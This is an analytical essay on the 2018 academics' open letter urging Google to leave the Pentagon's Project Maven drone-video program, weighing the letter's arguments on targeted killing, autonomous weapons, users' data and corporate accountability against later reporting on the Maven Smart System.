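# The 2018 Academics' Letter Supporting Google Employees Against Project Maven

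## How the letter came about and who signed it

On 14 May 2018 three academics, Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro, published an open letter on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers that seeks limits on robot weapons. They demanded that Google end its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied machine learning to drone video. They also demanded that Google commit not to develop military technology or let armed forces use the personal data it had collected. Finally, they called on the company to keep out of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack, and to support efforts to ban them. By 25 June, 1,179 people had signed, according to the list in ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*.

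The letter was addressed to Larry Page, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, and to three Google executives: Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, and Fei-Fei Li, the cloud business's chief scientist. It supported a protest against Project Maven that Google employees had started nearly three months earlier.

### Project Maven and Google's part in it

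Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to "augment or automate" the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against Islamic State. The Pentagon had far more footage than its analysts could watch. That December, the defence analyst Allen (2017) described teams working around the clock to analyse a fraction of one drone's footage, counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into spreadsheets.

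Maven's solution was fairly ordinary computer vision. People labelled objects by hand in more than 150,000 images, engineers trained neural networks on them, and the networks flagged similar objects in new footage for an analyst to review. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, told an industry audience in 2017 that it would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

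Accounts differ on how well the early software worked. Allen reported strong praise from users after the first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a 2026 book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, who conducted hundreds of interviews for it. In Manson's account, special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, and more than half of its detections were wrong even after a contractor had helped them get some use out of it. Her account is probably more reliable, since Allen was writing within weeks of the software first being deployed.

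Accounts of the project's purpose also differ. Cukor said publicly that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects.

By September 2017, Google had joined Project Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, an arrangement that kept Google's name out of sight. In emails reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black, who led sales to the US government, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. Greene later told staff that the contract was for "only" $9 million. Black also wrote that spending would reach $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept took this as a forecast of Google's own revenue, but she may have meant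 only the budget of the whole program. In the same exchange, Li, who would be one of the letter's four addressees, warned her colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media".

In public Google described a modest contribution. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo report by Conger and Cameron that broke the story in March 2018, quoted a spokesperson who said the company was providing tools from TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data, and "for non-offensive uses only". But Google was doing more than providing software the Pentagon could have downloaded itself. According to an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the Air Force analysts who would test the product from June 2018. The week before, the general in charge of Maven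 had met 50 members of the team at Google. Engineers were continually reworking the product with the military, including its user interface, and were considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases" than detecting and classifying objects.

Suchman, Irani and Asaro had written that Google was supplying engineering expertise as well as open-source software. The leaked documents, which came out about two weeks after their letter, support this claim. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon had barred the release of all 5,000 pages of its documents on Google's work for Maven, so a fuller account may not appear for a long time.

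### The revolt inside Google

Most Google employees learned of the contract in late February 2018, when a colleague wrote an unsanctioned post about it on the company's internal social network. According to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), several senior engineers had already been objecting privately. At a weekly all-staff meeting in March, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Google cofounder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question was itself a powerful voice. His answer did not satisfy many people. Executives then held three town halls on the ethics of AI, while staff organisers got a Maven question into the all-staff meeting every week, handed out stickers and counted resignations.

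A group of employees also wrote to Pichai. Their letter, which South Asia Citizens Wire's *USA* (2018) reproduces in full, begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked Google to cancel the project immediately, and to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology. Greene had already assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The employees answered that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those tasks.

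The letter became public on 4 April, when *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 people had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers. Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000. That month the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of workers from across the industry, started a petition asking Google to drop Maven and other companies, including IBM and Amazon, to refuse work for the Defense Department.

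Gizmodo (2018) then reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, the first known mass resignation at Google in protest at a business decision. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that could end in someone's death, and some thought that Google should do no military work at all. Others were as angry about how executives had behaved as about the contract itself, because management had promised an update on an ethics policy within a few weeks, and months later no policy had appeared. One of those resigning said, "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave." Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, also quit, and told Kowitt that the project had felt like "such a betrayal".

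The news of the resignations and the academics' letter came out on the same day. Gizmodo's story on the resignations described the letter as released "today", and Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018) had relayed that story by the evening of 14 May. A later reposting of the letter, ICRAC's *Int'l Committee for Robot Arms Control writes letter in support of Google* (2018), is mistakenly dated 15 April.

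The academics adopted both of the employees' requests and added a demand that Google keep users' personal data away from the military and a call for an international treaty against autonomous weapons. Their opening paragraph reads as though the employees had also made the demand about data, but the employee letter mentions users' trust and contains no request about data.

### ICRAC and the three authors

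Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Robert Sparrow and Asaro founded ICRAC in 2009, and it sits on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition. By 2018 ICRAC had spent years arguing at the United Nations for a ban on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The letter put the same position to Google in its third demand.

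Asaro, the committee's vice chair, is a philosopher who teaches media studies at The New School in New York and has written on the ethics and law of robot weapons. He and Suchman had testified on the subject before the United Nations.

Suchman is an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University in England. She spent about two decades at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where she became known for studying how people struggled with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that the machine went wrong because it had access to so little of what its users were doing. That argument also bears on software that labels people and vehicles from the air. In the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* (2018), she said her greatest worry about Maven was that it would deepen the drone program's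 reliance on "profiling and guilt by association".

Irani worked at Google for four years as a product designer and left in 2007 for graduate school. By 2018 she was an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, studying technology work and the people who do it. She told Business Insider that while she was working on Google's search history feature, a project manager told her that "privacy is kind of like boiling a frog," meaning that people get used to it if you go slowly. She had not felt able to object at the time, and gave this as one reason for speaking up about Maven.

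### The signatures

The letter's writers first approached people they knew. The French sociologist Casilli (2018) writes in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* that he was among the first to sign, after Irani invited him. Once the letter was public, anyone could sign it, and sympathetic sites shared it. One was the blog Geographical Imaginations, whose author hoped for "(many) more signatures" in a 17 May post, *Googled* (2018).

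More than 90 academics had signed the letter when it was released, according to the Gizmodo passage in Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Business Insider soon counted at least 260, and The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* reported nearly 300 on 15 May. The New School's *Media Studies’ Peter Asaro Urges Google to Withdraw from Controversial Pentagon Contract* quotes a Guardian article of 16 May in which the letter's writers gave a figure of more than 700. By about 18 May there were more than 900, according to a single outlet, the World Socialist Web Site, in *Academics protest Google’s role in drone murder* (2018). So most of the signing happened within a week. Fewer than 280 more people signed over the next five weeks, during which Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

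ICRAC's page shows only the first hundred names, which are not a random sample and so can't be used to draw conclusions about the other thousand or so. The three authors come first, followed by a run of eminent people and, further down, a long stretch in alphabetical order by first name. The authors' own circles are well represented, with nine of the hundred, including Irani, giving San Diego as their university and six giving The New School. Titles and employers seem to be listed as people typed them in, and one entry, if genuine, belongs to a senior imagery analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

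Still, some of the signatories knew the technology well. Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, both signed. So did Toby Walsh, Bart Selman and Sharkey, who work on AI and robotics, and Ben Shneiderman, a leading figure in the study of how people use computers. Terry Winograd of Stanford, who also signed, had a closer connection to Google than any of them. He had been Larry Page's adviser in graduate school and, as Kowitt notes, later served on Google's technical advisory board. Page was the letter's first addressee.

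Social scientists and humanities scholars nonetheless make up much of the visible list. They include Anthony Giddens, the sociologist and member of the House of Lords, Noam Chomsky, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, and many of the senior scholars in science and technology studies, Suchman's field. Several of the anthropologists, among them Hugh Gusterson, Joseph Masco and David Price, had written at length about the American military and its relations with science.

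### Earlier campaigns

Severo Ornstein, who signed the letter, was a computer scientist retired from the Xerox laboratory where Suchman had worked. He helped to start Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility there in 1981 and became its first chairman. Suchman and Winograd were also founding members, and Winograd later became its national president. In the 1980s the group campaigned against the Pentagon's plans for computing, above all the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. It argued mainly that nobody should trust the software for such a system because nobody could test it under real conditions. The 2018 letter says that the history of military funding in computing "should not determine the field's path going forward", a case that at least three of its signatories had been making for more than thirty years.

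The campaign against autonomous weapons was more recent. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires a person to have real judgement over each use of force. The letter appealed to governments and the public, and it named no company.

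In April 2018, about a month before the letter to Google, Walsh organised a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a joint laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. More than fifty researchers said they would not collaborate with KAIST until its president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave the assurance within days, and they called off the boycott. The letter to Google contained no such threat. Its signatories did not say they would turn down Google's grants or stop sending it their students, and any leverage lay with the employees.

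## The argument about drone strikes and autonomous weapons

Suchman, Irani and Asaro packed their military argument into two dense paragraphs. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. Maven's software labels objects in drone video for human analysts.
2. The US military relies on drone video for targeted killing. This includes signature strikes, in which it attacks people it cannot identify because their behaviour fits a pattern.
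3. Lawyers dispute the legality of these strikes, and biased categories shape who counts as a target.
4. More accurate image analysis would cure neither problem.
5. As commanders come to see the software as reliable, they will feel tempted to weaken human review or drop it.
6. Drones that kill without human supervision are then "just a short step away".

The letter's objection to existing drone strikes and its forecast about autonomous weapons don't depend on each other. Either would have been a reason for Google to leave Maven, so a critic of the letter has to answer both.

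### The evidence in 2018

The academics took their facts about Maven from Defense One, a news site that covers the American military. According to the letter on ICRAC's site, special operations forces in the Middle East had tried the software on video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. The Pentagon planned to extend it to the larger Predator and Reaper, and eventually to Gorgon Stare, a set of airborne cameras that can watch a whole town at once. It also planned to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones.

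On the legal dispute, the letter cited statements by two United Nations special rapporteurs, Ben Emmerson and Christof Heyns, and a 2009 work by Murphy and Radsan on US law. It claimed only that the legality of the strikes had "come into question", which was plainly true. The laws of war allow attacks on combatants and forbid attacks on civilians. When fighters wear no uniform, an attacker has to infer from behaviour who is a fighter, and a signature strike rests entirely on that inference. The rules on killing are stricter outside a recognised battlefield.

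The academics cited two 2014 analyses of bias, one by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will and one by Wilke. Their main example was the blanket treatment of adult men as militants. Such a rule exposes men to attack and lowers the civilian death count in the military's records, because male bystanders who are killed are recorded as militants.

The weakest part of the academics' argument in 2018 was the connection between Maven and these strikes. They named no strike in which the software had played a part. The Pentagon had also described Maven's first task as helping the campaign against Islamic State, an open war in which the legal objections have less force than in a place like Pakistan. But later reporting supports the connection they inferred. Maven's software reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring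 group Airwars that draws on Katrina Manson's reporting. By then the United States had been running a covert campaign of raids and drone strikes in Somalia for over a decade.

Google responded that the technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". This was probably accurate about the software's own function, which was to draw boxes on video, but it poorly described what the boxes were for. The flag contributes to an attack if an analyst passes a flagged vehicle on to someone who is deciding whether to attack it.

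### Hitting a target and choosing one

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Suchman argued that better software would not make the strikes less bad, because people use "accuracy" to mean both that a missile hits what its operators aimed at and that they had good grounds for aiming at it. A more precise missile does not help its operators tell who is a terrorist. Yet Suchman quoted John Brennan, Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who said in 2012 that the precision of drones made them perhaps the best weapon ever for telling an al-Qaeda terrorist from an innocent civilian.

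Critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that Suchman's old campaign group had opposed, drew a similar distinction in the 1980s. They pointed out that software can meet its specification exactly and still fail because the specification doesn't fit the world.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier identifies pickup trucks and rifles in drone video without error. Analysts apply a rule that any truck carrying armed men to a certain compound twice in a week is a legitimate target. But farmers in this district carry rifles, and the compound stands beside the only well. In one month 200 trucks fit the rule, and ten of them carry militants. The classifier finds all 200, which puts 190 farmers' trucks on the target list. A classifier that missed half the trucks at random would list about 95 farmers' trucks, so the more accurate software puts about twice as many farmers in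 danger.

A real case from October 2019 looks similar. During the raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men inside died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Shabibi reports that Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and people wrongly treated it as a threat. Google had described roughly this arrangement, in which software flags something and a human reviews it, though its contract had ended months earlier.

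Suchman's account of how analysts choose targets from video relies partly on a 2013 article by Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Long quoted a technologist at the arms maker Northrop Grumman, who said that when friend and enemy look the same, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Suchman objected that software cannot see actions, only changes between frames of video. "Activity" therefore comes to mean movement, and movement that is unusual for the area becomes grounds for suspicion. She had warned about this profiling in 2018, telling the Future of Life Institute that analysts would depend on it to get any signal out of so much data. She added that automating targeted killing further "will only make it less accountable".

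To show how uncertain the choice of targets already was, Suchman used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of people killed in drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 through 2015:

| Category | Killed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-value targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Civilians | 534 | 16.0% |
| Other | 2,565 | 76.7% |
| Total | 3,341 | 100% |

The 2,565 people this table lists as "Other" were not necessarily civilians. Many may have been ordinary fighters, who are lawful targets in an armed conflict, and the US government may have known more about them than outside monitors could establish. But because three-quarters of the dead fall into this category, nobody outside the government can check a claim that the strikes distinguished well between militants and civilians.

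The count also ends more than a year before Maven began, so it can't show what automation did. Suchman's conclusion that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" such operations goes further than her evidence. She did establish that software working under the same targeting rules would inherit their faults. Whether it would make things worse depends on what else it changed, especially how many strikes the military carried out.

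### Whether AI could prevent mistakes

The best reply appeared a few weeks before the academics' letter, in response to the employees' letter. In Just Security's *Google Employees’ Ire Over DoD’s AI Work*, a former national security official argued that if AI could reduce human error, there was a duty to use it. The writer suggested that correcting an analyst's mistake might reduce civilian casualties or reveal that a planned strike could drive people toward militant groups, and cited Larry Lewis, an expert on AI and civilian harm.

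This reply has some force against the letter, because many civilian deaths begin with someone misreading an image. In 2010, US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan after drone crews, analysts and ground troops mistook a group of travellers for a threat. Software that reliably identified the children in the group might have prevented the attack. The security scholar Lauren Wilcox, whom Suchman quotes on this case, thought that seeing more clearly was unlikely to help when viewers already feel that the people they are watching are dangerous. Better software might help in some strikes and not in others, and finding out how often would require data.

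The data from Somalia do not support the reply. In the two years before Maven arrived, Airwars recorded 64 strikes attributed to US forces, which killed at least 25 civilians. In the following two years it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's version of the investigation. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose, from about 0.39 to 0.52.

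The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* gives good reasons not to conclude from its headline that the software was to blame. Shortly before Maven arrived, Donald Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration also loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures therefore don't show that Maven increased civilian deaths, but the evidence that it reduced them is no stronger.

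Lewis's more recent comments give the reply only lukewarm support. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that in his experience civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He still thinks AI tools could help prevent civilian harm, but he said militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

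Lewis and the academics hold similar views on this point. The academics wrote that the problems required greater accountability and a better understanding of conditions on the ground, and Lewis wants militaries to check the results of their strikes. Even the former official who wrote in Just Security urged critics to press for a debate about the wars themselves and the president's powers to wage them. The academics also concluded that Google should not supply the software in the meantime.

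### How Maven became a targeting system

Manson argues, partly from her interviews with Robert Work, that Maven's backers wanted it for targeting from the outset. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that for Work AI had always been about two forms of autonomy: autonomy "at rest", meaning a system that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons, and autonomy "on the move", meaning robots and drones that go first into combat.

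Manson based much of her account on weekly interviews over a year with Drew Cukor, the project's chief, and people recalling a project that later succeeded may remember more foresight than they had. But some evidence dates from the time. In November 2017, in remarks that Allen quoted, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, described it as the spark for AI across the rest of the Defense Department. Anyone who read those remarks had reason to expect the work to go beyond labeling video.

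According to Manson, Google was to supply algorithms that detected and classified objects in drone video, along with a user interface. Cukor imagined the interface as a kind of Google Earth for war, with coordinates on a digital map. When Google decided not to renew its contract, Cukor flew to the data company Palantir and asked it to build the interface instead. Over six months Palantir developed a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System.

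In a 2020 exercise at an Army base in North Carolina, software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). By March 2026 the Pentagon had made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. The system draws on satellites, radar and intelligence reports as well as drones, and it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). It also uses large language models, which Google's 2018 work did not involve.

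The academics were right about where the program was going, and Google's "non-offensive" label looks worse now than it did then. That doesn't make Google responsible for what the Maven Smart System does, since another company built it years later with different technology. No public evidence shows how much of Google's work survived in it, or whether Google's executives knew how far Cukor's plans went.

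### What happened to human review

The record is more mixed on whether Maven removed humans from targeting than on whether it became a targeting system. Manson found that the people developing the Maven Smart System counted six points at which a human took part in the cycle that can end in a strike. With the system's help, computers were replacing humans at three of the six, and the human's role was becoming supervisory at one. Humans still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of work between humans and computers may have changed since.

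Military leaders often promise that a human will always be in the loop. As Manson pointed out to Hendrix, Defense Department policy does not require this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean little more than supervision.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put this under far greater pressure. With the Maven Smart System's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), a Verge article about Manson's book. The average of about one target every 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone spent on each decision, because many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the targets in advance.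 Manson cautioned that the pace might not be due to AI, though US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told her that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review each target that meaningful human control is becoming harder to ensure.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) reports 123 people killed. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

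Public information about the causes of the Minab school strike comes from press reports. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and excessive use of Maven as contributing causes. The headline of a French article relaying this report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, makes the much stronger claim that Palantir's AI was the origin of the strike. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the basic problem was that the site had changed and the military had not adequately updated its record.

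The academics' argument applies even if the software did not malfunction. A system may be working as designed when it passes on an out-of-date record, and a missile that hits the recorded coordinates is accurate. The failure is then in the choice of target, where Suchman had located it. But out-of-date records and overwhelmed crews can also lead to deaths without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 passengers, and investigators blamed human error. Showing that Maven made Minab more likely would require knowing whether analysts with more time, or less confidence in the system, would have noticed the school. Reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI suggest that they might have.

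According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. This puts the error-reduction argument into practice. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir has also begun to pitch its targeting technology as a way to protect civilians. Neither Central Command nor Palantir has yet published results that would let outsiders judge whether its approach works.

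### The short step to autonomous weapons

The academics expected commanders to trust the software first and relax their supervision afterwards, but users in Somalia had very little trust in the early software. Its detections flickered on and off because it assessed each frame of video separately. Sceptics began to change their minds only when it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, but Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky" for years.

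The push toward autonomous weapons has come largely from planning for a war over Taiwan rather than from drone strikes. American planners fear that China would jam the links between drones and their operators, so a drone would have to find and pursue its target alone. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon started Replicator, a program to produce cheap attack drones. It also tried to give drones Maven algorithms that could recognise Chinese ships, but this went badly. Sea spray on a lens could make the software lose its target, and the drone makers preferred their own systems.

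Manson reports that Maven's staff were trying from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles, and she calls the campaigners' concerns about this "well-founded". She also reports that some fully autonomous weapons already exist, and *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses others in testing. The academics were therefore right about the move toward autonomous weapons, but it has taken more than eight years so far, and commanders' trust in object recognition was not its main cause.

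The academics' focus on fully autonomous weapons also left a gap. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's reporting, notes that the definition under discussion at the United Nations covers a single system that both selects a target and strikes it. A treaty using that definition would not cover the Maven Smart System, which finds targets but leaves the decision to strike to a person.

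## The argument about what Google owed its users, its staff and the public

Suchman, Irani and Asaro's second argument was that a company with so much access to the lives of people around the world should not serve one country's armed forces. Google keeps people's email, calendars, photographs and videos, and gives them directions. This argument would apply even if every drone strike were lawful and every target correct.

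### Users in every country

In the letter on ICRAC's site, the academics wrote that a global company's responsibilities must match "the transnational makeup" of its users. They thought Google, Microsoft and Amazon were instead forming a "dangerous alliance" with the American military.

The principle doesn't rule anything out by itself. Boeing sells fighter jets to the US Navy and airliners that carry passengers of every nationality, yet few people think it has betrayed those passengers. Google's users also don't all want the same thing. A Gmail user living under Islamic State in 2017 might have welcomed anything that helped the American military, while one in rural Somalia had good reason to fear it.

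The academics next wrote that using personal data for military purposes would violate the trust on which Google's business rests and endanger its users' lives and human rights. This claim is important to their argument because Google differs from Boeing mainly in the data it holds.

They offered no evidence that Google had done this, and wrote of the "possible integration" of Google's data with military surveillance data and of what would follow "should Google decide" to use it. Two days later, in The Guardian's *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped* (2018), they added that the AI in Maven was "potentially built in part" on personal data. That is a different worry from looking up a suspect's location history alongside drone video, which would expose that person to attack. Training an image classifier on millions of users' photographs would reveal nothing about any one of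 them to the Pentagon, though many might still object.

In March a Google spokesperson had told Fortune (2018) that the military would use the technology only to recognise images "on unclassified data". eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) quotes an April statement in which the company added that the models were based on unclassified data only, and that the software was open source and available to any Google Cloud customer. The claim about the data fits the Pentagon's disclosure that the training data was drone footage labelled by hand. But "unclassified" only means that the government has not marked something secret. That is also true of people's holiday photographs, so the statement did not rule out what the academics feared.

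No public evidence has since shown that Google gave the Pentagon personal data for Maven. The academics could still reasonably ask Google to promise not to do so in the future, especially in the spring of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when the public learned that a political consultancy had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users. But the claim about personal data was a weak reason to cancel the Maven contract.

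### Public debate and military money

The complaint about secrecy was better founded. The academics wrote that Google had entered military work without public debate, at home or abroad. A subcontract had kept Google's role hidden, although the Pentagon had announced Maven openly and Google's April statement called the project "well-publicized". Google had been on the project for about six months when it said in March and April that it was discussing the issues internally and with outsiders.

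Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, later agreed with part of this argument. According to FedScoop, he told an audience that Google had backed away because of a lack of transparency around the project, and that this might be the biggest lesson he took from it. But he wanted both sides to explain themselves better, while the academics wanted a debate that could end in a refusal.

A defender of Maven could reply that it did have democratic backing, since an elected Congress funds the Pentagon and an elected president commands it. That is a serious reply where Americans are concerned, but it doesn't apply to people in Somalia or Yemen, who live under the drones and cannot vote in American elections. The academics had them in mind when they asked for international deliberation, but they named no body to carry it out beyond "global civil society and diplomatic institutions".

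Finally, the academics argued that past military funding should not determine the path of computer science. The Pentagon paid for much of early computing, including the network that grew into the internet, and people sometimes infer that computer scientists should not object to military work now. In The Guardian, the academics pointed to the tech industry's current power, arguing that companies as rich as Google can afford to turn the Pentagon down.

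Cavanaugh, an Army major writing that spring, drew the opposite lesson from history. He argued that tanks, radar and the atomic bomb had all come from the technological frontier of their day, so companies at today's frontier will inevitably be drawn into war. He may well be right about the frontier as a whole, but the academics' argument required only that a given company could refuse a given contract.

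### What the authors added in the press

The Guardian article was blunter than the letter. The letter said that the legality of targeted killing had "come into question", while the article called the drone program "arguably illegal" and later referred, without qualification, to "illegal drone strikes".

The letter also made two new points. It called on Google to respect its employees' right to refuse work they find immoral or unethical. It also borrowed a phrase from "How to Make AI That's Good for People", an essay Fei-Fei Li had published in The New York Times two months earlier, and asked Google to widen its idea of "good" by listening to its critics and its idea of "people" to include those already subject to drone strikes and data surveillance. This was a fair test, because Li had written about people in general, and a company can't claim to serve people in general while leaving out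 those its software is watching.

In an interview with Business Insider that week, Irani explained why she didn't think good intentions at Google were enough. She described her former colleagues as "super nice" and very intelligent people who mostly wanted the best for the world, but she had also seen financial pressure push managers toward questionable decisions. She said it was "an important sign of danger" that such well-meaning people could end up contributing to "unaccountable killing". Google couldn't fix the problem she described by replacing individuals, because each person could do a reasonable job while nobody had to answer for the result.

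### Who gets to decide

People on both sides of the Maven dispute often conflated three ideas: engineers refusing work they think is wrong, staff having a say over which contracts their employer signs, and the public controlling what AI its armed forces use. It is possible to accept one of these and reject the others.

The authors clearly claimed the individual right to refuse, but they didn't say what it should involve, such as whether Google would have to find an objector other work at the same pay. Few people dispute the basic idea. James Holmes, the general in charge of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said about the Google affair that dissent "is part of being an American", according to Axios' *What we're reading*, even though he worried that other companies would follow. But an individual right would have done little to stop Maven, because Google could have moved its objectors to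 other teams and continued the project.

The authors backed the employees' demand to cancel Maven, and Irani said Google should always at least listen to its workers, but neither position gives workers a vote or a veto over contracts. The petition had too few signatures to justify one anyway. Gregory Allen, the defence analyst who had described Maven's early days, pointed out in Nature's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018) that roughly 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees had signed, which is just under 5%. The other 95% may have agreed, disagreed or been afraid to sign. The authors supported the petitioners because they agreed with them about Maven, a reason that doesn't depend on how many people signed.

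The academics cared most about public control, but they developed that claim the least. Business Insider reported that Irani wanted a much larger debate across society and did not think either Google or the military should have the final word on AI weapons. Public control can limit the authority of employees as well as executives. If Congress had debated Maven for a year and approved it by a large majority, an engineer could still have declined to work on it, but a staff veto would have let the employees of one private company overrule elected representatives. The academics would probably not have accepted the vote as final either, because it would also have affected people abroad, which is why they demanded a treaty.

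### Moral hazard

In June 2018 two defenders of Maven accused Google's employees of moral hazard, the economists' term for taking risks because someone else will bear the consequences. They argued that engineers in California were keeping their own consciences clear while soldiers and civilians elsewhere suffered the effects of worse technology.

Allen argued in Nature that the military would take up AI as surely as it had once taken up electricity. If so, refusing to work with the military can't keep AI out of war, and it deprives the military of talented researchers whose advice could help it stay within ethical limits.

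Robert Work, who had created Maven, argued at a conference in Washington on 26 June that it could save lives. He said that three seven-person teams working constantly could look through only about 15% of the video, and that the software was meant to solve this problem. He had thought image analysis was the least objectionable place for the Pentagon to start with AI. He conceded that it "might end up with us taking a shot" (Tadjdeh, *Google Versus The Pentagon*), but said it might equally save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians. He also complained that the employees had never talked to the Defense Department, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*.

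Work used the figure of 500 as an illustration and gave no estimate to support it. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports that speakers later that day were uneasy with it. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, said that counting lives saved obscures a technology's knock-on effects. Christina Monaco of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who was not an opponent of Maven, asked how anyone would count the lives saved by avoiding an action.

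The academics would reply to Work that better video analysis doesn't help when the rules for choosing targets are bad. That argument works for targeted killing, but not for an analyst who uses drone video to spot an ambush in time to warn a patrol. The letter doesn't discuss such uses, and I think this is the biggest weakness in its case against Maven as a whole.

### Engaging with the military

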